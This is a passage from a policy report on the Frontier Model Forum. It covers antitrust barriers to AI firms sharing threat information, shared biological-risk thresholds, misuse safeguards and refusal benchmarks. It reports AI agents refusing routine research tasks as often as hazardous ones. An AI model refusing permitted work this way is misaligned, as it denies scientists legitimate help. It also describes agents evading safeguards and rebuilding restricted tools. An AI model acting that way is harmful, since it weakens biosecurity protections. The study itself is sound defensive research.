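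Meserole, the Forum's director, made more specific requests to Congress in June. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. It also says companies need to know when the public could obtain information they had volunteered to an agency. Asking for guidance on existing law is milder than asking for a new law, but the Forum, which promises not to lobby, was still asking the government for something that would benefit its members.

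### Using the channel against copying

The most specific press reports about the channel concern Chinese competitors. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do it legitimately, and they call it adversarial when an outsider does it on a large scale against the terms of service. Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's summary of proposed legislation, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

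The companies have a commercial motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reported that US authorities estimate this copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars in revenue each year.

Safety is also a motive, and it applies to biology. A copied model can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards. If the copier releases it for anyone to download, no company monitors what users ask. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the June hearing, warned that this could put help with biological weapons in the hands of "the people most determined to use it", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

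Fraudulent accounts easily fit the agreement's category of threats, so the members don't seem to have stretched its terms. The episode shows that they cooperate when doing so serves both safety and revenue. A harder test would be a warning that goes against the sender's own interests, such as an admission that its forthcoming model gives novices dangerous help. There is no public evidence that any member has sent one.

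Cooperation was limited even against copying. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reported Meserole's testimony that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". This is compatible with Bloomberg's story, which was about detection. Apparently the members felt able to share information about what an attack looked like, but not to discuss a joint response.

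### Why a conversation about safety can be illegal

Agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, whatever their subject. US courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

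In the virology example, telling the other five companies about the jailbreak would be unlikely to hurt any customer. Telling them the new model's release date would be riskier, because they could adjust their own launches. If all six agreed to delay their next models by three months to improve their safeguards, they would be limiting output together. According to Just Security's article, such a coordinated delay could be a *per se* violation.

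Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's defence that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

Companies may also avoid conduct that is probably lawful. A March 2026 article in Lawfare argued that a perceived risk of antitrust enforcement alone can deter them. A researcher who wants to call a counterpart at another company has to ask a lawyer first, and the lawyer has little official guidance to consult. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Just Security's article found that they had issued nothing specific to AI security by August 2026.

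Commentators disagree about how much antitrust law holds the companies back. The Just Security article calls it a central factor, but it was written by people who had helped to develop the legislation it recommends. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis from September 2026, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's record partly supports Miller, since six rivals have exchanged jailbreaks under existing law with their lawyers' approval. Antitrust law therefore seems to require care in sharing ordinary biological warnings, but not to justify withholding them. It is a much more serious obstacle to a joint delay.

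### The precedent from cybersecurity

Companies that defend computer networks went through the same argument a decade earlier. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some firms hesitated to share information about attacks because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Their statement did not protect firms from private lawsuits or state law, so in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts specified kinds of sharing from the antitrust laws.

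Companies in many industries also exchange warnings about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), such as Health-ISAC in the health sector. Meserole said the Forum's channel complements these centres and advised Congress to build on existing channels instead of creating new institutions.

Warnings about biology can be riskier to share than the warnings hospitals exchange about cyberattacks. A hospital can often warn others by circulating a list of malicious internet addresses, which is no use to the attacker who already controls them. A warning about biology may describe a way to cause serious harm, and any additional recipient could leak it. This is a good reason to limit the number of recipients, but it doesn't justify using Forum membership to choose them, since a smaller developer might have the same flaw and adequate security.

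A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026 would extend the cybersecurity approach to AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, covers six kinds of risk, including AI that could substantially help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The bill would let companies share information and assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model, but only after giving the Justice Department written notice.

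The protection would be a defence in court, and the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. The bill doesn't protect price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging price information. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the overall danger. The government would have to withhold the notices from the public, so rivals could agree to hold back a model over a biological danger without their customers or anyone else outside government learning of the notice.

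Google supports the bill, according to Schiff's office, but the Forum is not among the named supporters. The American Institute of Physics, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the bill beyond its introduction. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

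### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

In September 2026, the dispute moved from sharing warnings to slowing AI down. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. He wanted the government to mediate safety discussions between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly supported the proposals the same day, although Altman said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption.

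Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement to slow development, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

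The plaintiffs still have to show that the four executives' public agreement counts as an agreement under the law. As Huamani describes it, the suit is about the pace of development, not confidential warnings, so a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't necessarily threaten the Forum's channel. But the suit does confirm, as Just Security pointed out in its article a month earlier, that guidance from federal agencies can't stop private plaintiffs, and it gives cautious company lawyers a real case to cite.

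The request for a waiver was poorly received in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the effort "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the proposed exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and offered their own plan for structuring safety talks.

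In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered a question about companies that agree to slow or coordinate new releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first. The Chamber didn't name the experts, and it asked about slowdowns, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would oppose a law that protected only warnings.

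Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a plan under antitrust law. A 2026 ProMarket article also suggested them as a way to keep a security coalition of AI companies from becoming a front for a cartel. According to Just Security's article, the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. But the Forum's channel has fixed categories and fixed rules on use, so the department could review the arrangement once without reviewing each warning. A letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but because the department publishes its replies, it would give outsiders their first independent account of how the channel works.

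## The shared threshold for biological risk, May 2025 to 2026

On 12 May 2025, six weeks after announcing the information-sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus on when a model becomes dangerous in biology (*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, 2025). A model crosses the shared threshold if it can give people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying a biological threat. According to the Forum, its members' safety frameworks typically contained slight variations on this idea.

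The variations in the threshold matter because a company applying it has to decide who is getting help, what to compare the model with, how much help is too much, and what the person must be able to do with that help.

### Why companies chose capability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from February 2025, compares four ways of drawing the line.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing power used to train a model. That amount is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so a threshold can miss small models that are dangerous and include large ones that are harmless. The Forum thinks compute thresholds are useful at best as a first filter.

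A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In an invented example, a company might refuse to release a model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in a million. Aviation regulators can set limits like this because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI. Setting a risk threshold also requires deciding how much danger is acceptable in return for the benefits, and the Forum said that people well beyond the companies should take part in that discussion.

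A company that sets an outcome-based threshold starts from a harm it wants to prevent. It writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause that harm, then tests whether the model would make them possible. Meta uses this approach. It is hard to write scenarios that are realistic and cover enough of the possibilities.

The most common kind is the capability threshold. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and is easier to measure than risk, so the Forum called capability thresholds an effective compromise. Companies that use one also don't have to name an acceptable number of deaths. Its weakness is that the danger from an ability depends on how people can use the model. The same ability is more worrying in a model that anyone can download and modify than in one whose users the company can monitor.

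A company may still be able to release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) describes two steps. The company first asks whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If so, it asks whether those safeguards would make the model acceptable. The shared biological threshold belongs to the first step. The Forum treated it as a prompt for more assessment or protection because a would-be attacker with good information may still lack a laboratory or materials.

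### Six versions of the threshold

An appendix to the May brief gives each member's wording. The table below summarises the part of each that is closest to the consensus, with some baselines taken from the June technical report. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | Who gets help | Compared with | How much help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material uplift" from expert-level, interactive instruction | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
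| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources as of 2023 | Significant assistance | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | Not stated in the threshold | Significant assistance that substantially increases ability | Cause a mass casualty event |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Enough for them to succeed | Carry out complex chemical and biological work |
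| Microsoft ("critical" level) | A low-skilled actor | Tools and information available now, including downloadable models | Significantly lower barriers | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI ("high" level) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful assistance | Create known biological or chemical threats |

Google DeepMind's version is the exception because it covers people whom the consensus leaves out, such as a trained virologist working alone with little money, who is low-resourced but not low-skilled. OpenAI and Microsoft also define beginners differently. A science graduate could be a novice under OpenAI's definition, while Microsoft counts someone with a scientific or technical education as medium-skilled and has a separate, lower risk level for help to such people.

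Small differences in wording can also affect which models cross a threshold. Anthropic joins its list of things a person might do with "or", while Amazon requires the person to produce *and* deploy a weapon, and to do so reliably. A model that was very good at helping people obtain a weapon but useless for the other steps could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. The Forum said that all the thresholds describe the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the wording it quotes from Meta, which is about whether the group could succeed, contains none of these words.

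The companies agree that a model becomes a special concern when it can substitute for training that a would-be attacker lacks. Several members also had thresholds for help to highly trained people, such as help designing a novel weapon, but the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. In its July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools, the Forum discussed the dangers from both groups without setting a threshold for either.

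### One model, three baselines

Suppose that 15% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with a new model. Other novices try the same task without it. With the tools of 2021, 5% succeed. With the online resources of 2023, 8% succeed, and with the other tools available today, 12% do. (All four numbers are invented.)

Suppose a model makes people 3 times as likely to succeed as they were with 2021 tools, about 1.9 times as likely as with 2023 resources, and 1.25 times as likely as with today's. Suppose also that every company treats a doubling as significant, although none has adopted that rule. The model then crosses OpenAI's threshold, falls just short of Anthropic's May 2025 threshold, and falls far short of Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's. Google DeepMind's threshold specifies no baseline, so it is unclear whether the model crosses it. The companies could therefore reach different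 conclusions about whether the model is dangerous even if they agreed on all the facts.

A baseline fixed in the past keeps the standard steady, but it is awkward to use because testers would have to give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021, before chatbots were widespread. In its technical report, the Frontier Model Forum also objected that a fixed standard could hold back a careful company while less careful rivals carry on, and that the threat can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

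Measuring each new model against a baseline of the best tools already available can hide a growing danger, as in the yeast trial. The Forum calls this "risk creep". If each new model makes novices 1.25 times as likely to succeed as the best tools before it, a success rate of 12% rises to 15%, then to about 19%, 23% and 29%. None of the four models nearly doubles the rate, but together they more than double it. If one company recklessly releases a dangerous model, that also raises the baseline for everyone and can make the next company's model look harmless.

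Even the companies with fixed baselines said their safeguards could depend on what others did. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards in the same situation, provided that they stayed more conservative than the rival's and that it pressed for regulation. Under Google's framework, the company's protocols depended partly on whether others adopted similar ones.

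The Forum left the choice of baseline year open. Until the companies agree on one, they could at least publish the success rates behind a verdict, so that outsiders could see how much the verdict depended on the year chosen.

### Judging the evidence as a whole

The Frontier Model Forum advised companies to consider several kinds of evidence together, rather than rely on a single test, when judging whether a model helps with particular obstacles significantly more than baseline resources do. The brief lists five abilities: reasoning about possible threats at an expert level, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and troubleshooting, helping with release, and carrying out biological research autonomously.

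The brief also suggests which kinds of test suit which ability.

This is sensible, but the brief has no rule for combining mixed results. A model might, for example, beat specialists at troubleshooting, be no more useful than an internet search for acquiring materials, and leave the red-teamers in disagreement. The Forum acknowledged that nobody yet knew which combination of evidence would be enough.

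The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledged in the brief that the word "significant" is subjective, because developers have to use their own judgement about how much uplift is acceptable. It wrote that this may make it hard to compare companies, and suggested that a common definition might be useful. The Forum lists no later version of the brief among its publications.

### The first decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 later in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. The company explained in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the main tests, according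 to the company's report on the safeguards.

In one of those tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude without its safeguards. *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises Anthropic's published results, gives average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set a limit of 2.8 for this test, lower than the fivefold limit that Ho and Berg criticised, and decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8.

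Each average also had a margin of 13 points either way. If the internet group's true score was at the top of its range and the Opus group's at the bottom, the ratio would be 1.3. With the extremes reversed, it would be more than 6. The trial was too small to establish whether the model's true ratio was above or below 2.8. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic called such written exercises imperfect proxies for a real attempt.

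Jared Kaplan of Anthropic explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company did not claim to know that the model was risky, but "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

OpenAI reached a similar position in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks using a computer. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "high" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes the rating as a precaution, taken without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model rated high until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could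 aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said that releasing the agent without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

However, OpenAI's description of its own threshold had changed slightly. The test in the system card is whether the model could help a novice "create severe biological harm". In the framework wording that the Forum had quoted two months earlier, the test is whether the model could help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. The system card's test appears harder to meet, because a person might create a known threat without causing severe harm. The difference probably didn't affect the agent, which got the high rating anyway, but it shows how easily a company can change the meaning of its own threshold by paraphrasing it.

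NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. The praise seems deserved, because missing a model that helps attackers could lead to deaths, which is worse than needless safeguards keeping some scientists from getting answers to legitimate questions. OpenAI used the same reasoning for the thinking version of its next flagship model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

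In effect, Anthropic and OpenAI replaced the shared threshold with a stricter rule, under which a company adds safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The Forum's brief contains no such rule. The shared threshold also works well only if a company tests thoroughly and has to show that its model is safe, because a company that waits for proof of danger can avoid finding any by testing less.

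### What has changed since

The Forum vouched for the six wordings only as of May 2025 and has not published an updated table. The wordings of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft therefore record their policies in that month and may not match their present ones.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The policy now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. This threshold no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Its wording has also changed from "or deploy" to "and deploy", which brings it closer to Amazon's threshold.

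It also no longer includes the 2023 baseline, which now appears only as an example in a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons. In the invented case, a reader could no longer tell from the policy whether Anthropic should compare the model's 15% with 8% or with 12%.

The threshold for novel weapons has changed more. In May 2025, a model could cross Anthropic's higher threshold by substantially speeding up a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Now it must be able to replace the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing a novel weapon. A well-funded team would have to be able to use the model for work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts in the world. The weapon would also have to be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19.

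Much of this wording dates from a revision that took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic said in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the revision as a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but it is also narrower than the version in the Forum's appendix. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing anyone could have crossed the May 2025 threshold but would not cross this one. Two days after the revision took effect, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which it had tested against the novel-weapons threshold.

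Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its specific promises to delay a model depend on what competitors are doing and mostly concern models that can automate AI research. No biological threshold triggers these promises, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It defends the change by arguing that if one company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

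OpenAI's framework was still in use in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding next frontier critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that a model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, which is the level above "high". OpenAI had applied the same reasoning to a different danger with ChatGPT agent. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a CBRN category and names the Forum among the bodies it drew on. This is some evidence that the Forum's work influences a member's policy, though it doesn't show that the shared threshold changed anything in that policy.

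### Where the newest models stand

For Anthropic's strongest models, the question is now how much they could help experts rather than novices. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's testing of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reports that the model had likely crossed the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but that judgment takes safeguards into account, while the threshold concerns what the model can do.

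Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes how much that conclusion depended on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Human testing is probably better suited to the question, but it is slow, and outsiders can't easily repeat it.

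The higher threshold is also hard to test for and define. *AI and Biological Risk*, an analysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI both settled on two main biological thresholds, describes computational biology tasks on which Anthropic's models scored too high to rule out danger. Some of those scores were inflated because the models had already learned material they were supposed to work out. Anthropic also found it hard to say what level of ability should require stronger safeguards than ASL-3.

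The Forum has not published a list of which members' models have reached the shared threshold, or which companies have acted because they could not rule out that a model had reached it. Outsiders have to piece this together from each company's model reports. A one-page register would be the simplest way to check whether members apply the threshold in the same way, and it would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

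### Who decides what is significant?

Critics object that a threshold with an undefined central term leaves the decision to the company that wants to sell the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI's high level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. The experts who advise OpenAI on the matter are a group of its own leaders. Companies also differ in how thoroughly they test. The threshold is defined by how much people gain from a model, but most companies were judging it without measuring that. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, four of them Forum members, it credited only Anthropic with a trial of human uplift, though Meta had run one for its older Llama 3.

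The companies reply that nobody knows how to draw a sharper line. Anthropic can cite its own first policy, which fixed certain tests and safety margins in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a general duty to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now did so well on quick tests that the results could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold, and laboratory studies could not keep up with new releases.

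This explains well why the measurements are uncertain. In the Opus 4 trial, for example, Anthropic had a precise limit of 2.8, but the result was too imprecise to show whether the model had crossed it. But it doesn't explain why the rule itself has to be vague. The companies need no further science to choose 2021 or 2023 as a baseline, or to decide whether a person must be able to deploy a weapon or only produce one. They could also agree that doubling a novice's chance of success is significant, much as governments set a speed limit without proving that one mile per hour more is dangerous. The results would still be uncertain, but everyone would know which threshold the company was comparing them with.

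How much danger to accept isn't a scientific question. The Frontier Model Forum conceded in its technical report that the final decision about acceptable risks and benefits requires public discussion and "diverse stakeholder input". In the meantime, its members have been making that decision themselves, and Anthropic has found a drawback to this. It wrote that because it could not show that its models had definitely crossed the threshold, it had only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

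## Safeguards against misuse, from chatbots to agents, July 2025 to 2026

A company that finds its model has crossed a biological threshold, or can't rule this out, has to choose safeguards. The safety frameworks of the Frontier Model Forum's members named general measures but didn't say which suit biological risks. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, published on 30 July 2025, describes 21 candidate safeguards meant to stop people with legitimate access to a model from using it to cause mass harm. It leaves out measures that protect the safeguards themselves, such as defences against jailbreaks, so it covers only part of what a company needs.

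### Five kinds of safeguard

The most direct approach is to limit what the model can do. In data filtering, software searches the training material for dangerous content, such as detailed procedures for engineering pathogens, and removes it before the model learns from it. But much of this knowledge also helps people develop vaccines, and it is hard to filter out everything dangerous without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology. The Forum adds that a model may still infer dangerous information from harmless material.

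A company can also use refusal training to shape how a model behaves. Developers give the model examples of good responses, including refusals to help with weapons, and then reward it for the kinds of answer that human reviewers prefer. The model keeps its underlying knowledge and ability, so further training can undo the effect.

Detection and intervention take place while people are using the model. A monitoring system checks each prompt and answer for signs of weapons work and can block a reply that the model would otherwise give. The Forum warns that such a system may raise many false alarms and block legitimate scientific questions.

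Access control determines who can use a model and which of its abilities they can use. In a staged deployment, for example, a company first gives a new model to a small group of verified researchers, monitors its use, and then gives more people access. Monitoring gets harder as the number of users grows.

The last category covers defences outside the model, which AI companies can support but don't run. Cloud labs are commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote customers on automated equipment. Governments could license or audit these labs and make them check their customers. The Forum notes that regulation often lags behind the technology and that consistent global rules are hard to define. This category also includes synthesis screening, which rival chief executives later asked Congress to make mandatory.

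### What the members agree on

The Forum marked each of the 15 technical safeguards to show how widely the members' safety frameworks mentioned it and whether it was still experimental. It did not mark the six defences outside the model.

| Status in July 2025 | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| All members name it | Refusal training in its two standard forms; automated monitoring of prompts and answers |
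| Some members name it | Data filtering; removing knowledge after training ("unlearning", also marked experimental); training on feedback from another AI; specially trained classifiers; watching for suspicious patterns of use over time; staged deployment; blocking users in sanctioned countries |
| Experimental or proposed only | Specialised models that lack dangerous knowledge; training on false information; access that depends on the user's credentials and context; covertly slowing or degrading the service; identity checks; limits on a model's use of biological tools |

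All the members agreed on only two of the 15 measures, and both were in their frameworks before the Forum published its list. A mark is also weak evidence of what a company does, because a framework can mention a measure that the company doesn't use for biology or that doesn't work.

Two of the experimental ideas involve deceiving the user. A model trained on false information could give an attacker instructions that fail, and a degraded service could waste the attacker's time. But if the system wrongly suspected a student, the student might use a wrong answer in the laboratory. The Forum acknowledges this danger for both ideas.

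The Forum declined to rank the safeguards or recommend an "ideal combination", because researchers were still working out how to measure the safeguards' resistance to attack. It advised using several layers, choosing them for specific threats and testing whether they work, but it did not specify what results the tests had to show.

Outside researchers have ranked such measures. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* collects proposals from many sources, rates each on its likely feasibility and impact, and prioritizes seven strategies. The ranking is not necessarily right. One of the seven strategies is unlearning, which the Forum says people may be able to reverse with modest effort.

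The Forum's main argument for layering safeguards is that imperfect ones can protect well together if they fail in different ways. As an invented example, suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten. If the failures are independent, one request in 1,000 gets past all three, but if all three miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through, as it would with a single safeguard. A company therefore has to test its safeguards together, because the number of safeguards doesn't show that its model is safe.

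### When an agent runs the tools

The 2025 taxonomy is mainly about chatbots, which give people information. By July 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum published its brief on agents and biological tools, models could also do some of the work. Biological tools usually need a specialist to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. An agent can take over parts of each step.

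The Forum thinks an agent could make biological misuse easier for people without expertise by doing tasks that used to require years of training, and could increase the harm experts are able to cause by helping them search through many more designs and combine several tools in one project. The Forum also worries that agents could rebuild tools whose makers have restricted access to them.

Testing the model and the tool separately can miss both dangers. Suppose a company finds that its language model designs proteins badly, and the makers of a protein design tool find that untrained people can't run it. Despite these reassuring results, an agent that can run the tool would give those people an ability that neither test detected.

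Some evidence suggests that agents can choose and operate biological tools, although not reliably. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for RAND, a US policy research organisation. Many scored about 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design project. The agents could operate the two tools in the study, but most did so inconsistently. Models that developers keep on their own servers often declined tasks involving viral proteins.

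AI agents also seem able to rebuild biological AI tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test in which an agent had to recreate published tools from the scientific papers about them. OpenAI's model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Restricting access to a tool therefore gives limited protection once its makers have published in full how it works.

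The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Adding safeguards to more tools won't be enough, because Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found built-in safeguards ineffective against today's agents.

A model's safeguards may not carry over to an agent built on it either. *BioVeil MATRIX (2026)* presents evidence that AI agents for biology can fail to refuse harmful requests even when the same models refuse comparable requests on their own. A company that tests only its chatbot could therefore overestimate the safeguards on an agent that uses the same model.

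Agents also refuse legitimate work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, so their safeguards inconvenienced scientists without reliably identifying hazards.

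The Forum asks developers to test agents and tools together, including whether an agent can rebuild or modify a tool. For riskier work it suggests restricted access, extra authorisation, logs and human review. It also wants monitoring designed for agents, because warning signs may be spread over many actions, such as running code and fetching data, even if no single exchange looks suspicious. Developers might give trusted users access for defensive research before giving everyone the same abilities.

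Most of these requests are tentative. The only minimum in the brief is that developers and deployers should "consider" how mature a tool is and how the AI system behaves when using it, which a company could do without adding a safeguard.

### Measuring what models refuse

The Forum's briefs contain no measurements of how well members' safeguards work, but SecureBio has supplied some. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models from ten developers with three tiers of prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand.

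- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts).** These concern the narrow range of topics most useful for causing a catastrophe. A model should refuse them for everyone except a few vetted safety testers.
- **Biomedical dual-use research (149 prompts).** These concern research that someone could misuse. A model should answer verified scientists and refuse the general public.
- **Related biology (144 prompts).** These are harmless questions, some of them close to dangerous subjects. A model should always answer.

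Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times and combined the first two tiers into one refusal score. A reply counted as an answer even if it was incomplete or came with warnings. If the company's filters had not blocked the reply, three AI graders voted on whether the model had provided what the user asked for.

The score measures a company's policy on refusals. It doesn't measure uplift, because the graders didn't check whether the answers were correct. It also doesn't measure resistance to determined attackers, because the test used single questions without jailbreaks. Several AI firms helped pay for the benchmark's development, but Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the prompts, method or analysis.

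The table gives each developer's highest refusal score in the first run and the change in scores when the researchers retested four leading models on 2 July 2026.

| Developer | Forum member | Highest score, first run | Leading model, first run and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Claude Opus 4.8: 94.9%, then 95.0% |
| xAI | No | 80.2% (Grok 4.20) | Grok 4.20: 80.2%, then 68.0% |
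| OpenAI | Yes | 76.1% (o3-pro) | GPT-5.5: 67.2%, then 52.3% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 54.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 45.5%, then 73.5% |
| Z.ai | No | 33.4% (GLM 5.2) | Not repeated |
| Qwen | No | Just over 30% | Not repeated |
| Meta | Yes | Below 30% (Llama 3.3 70B) | Not repeated |
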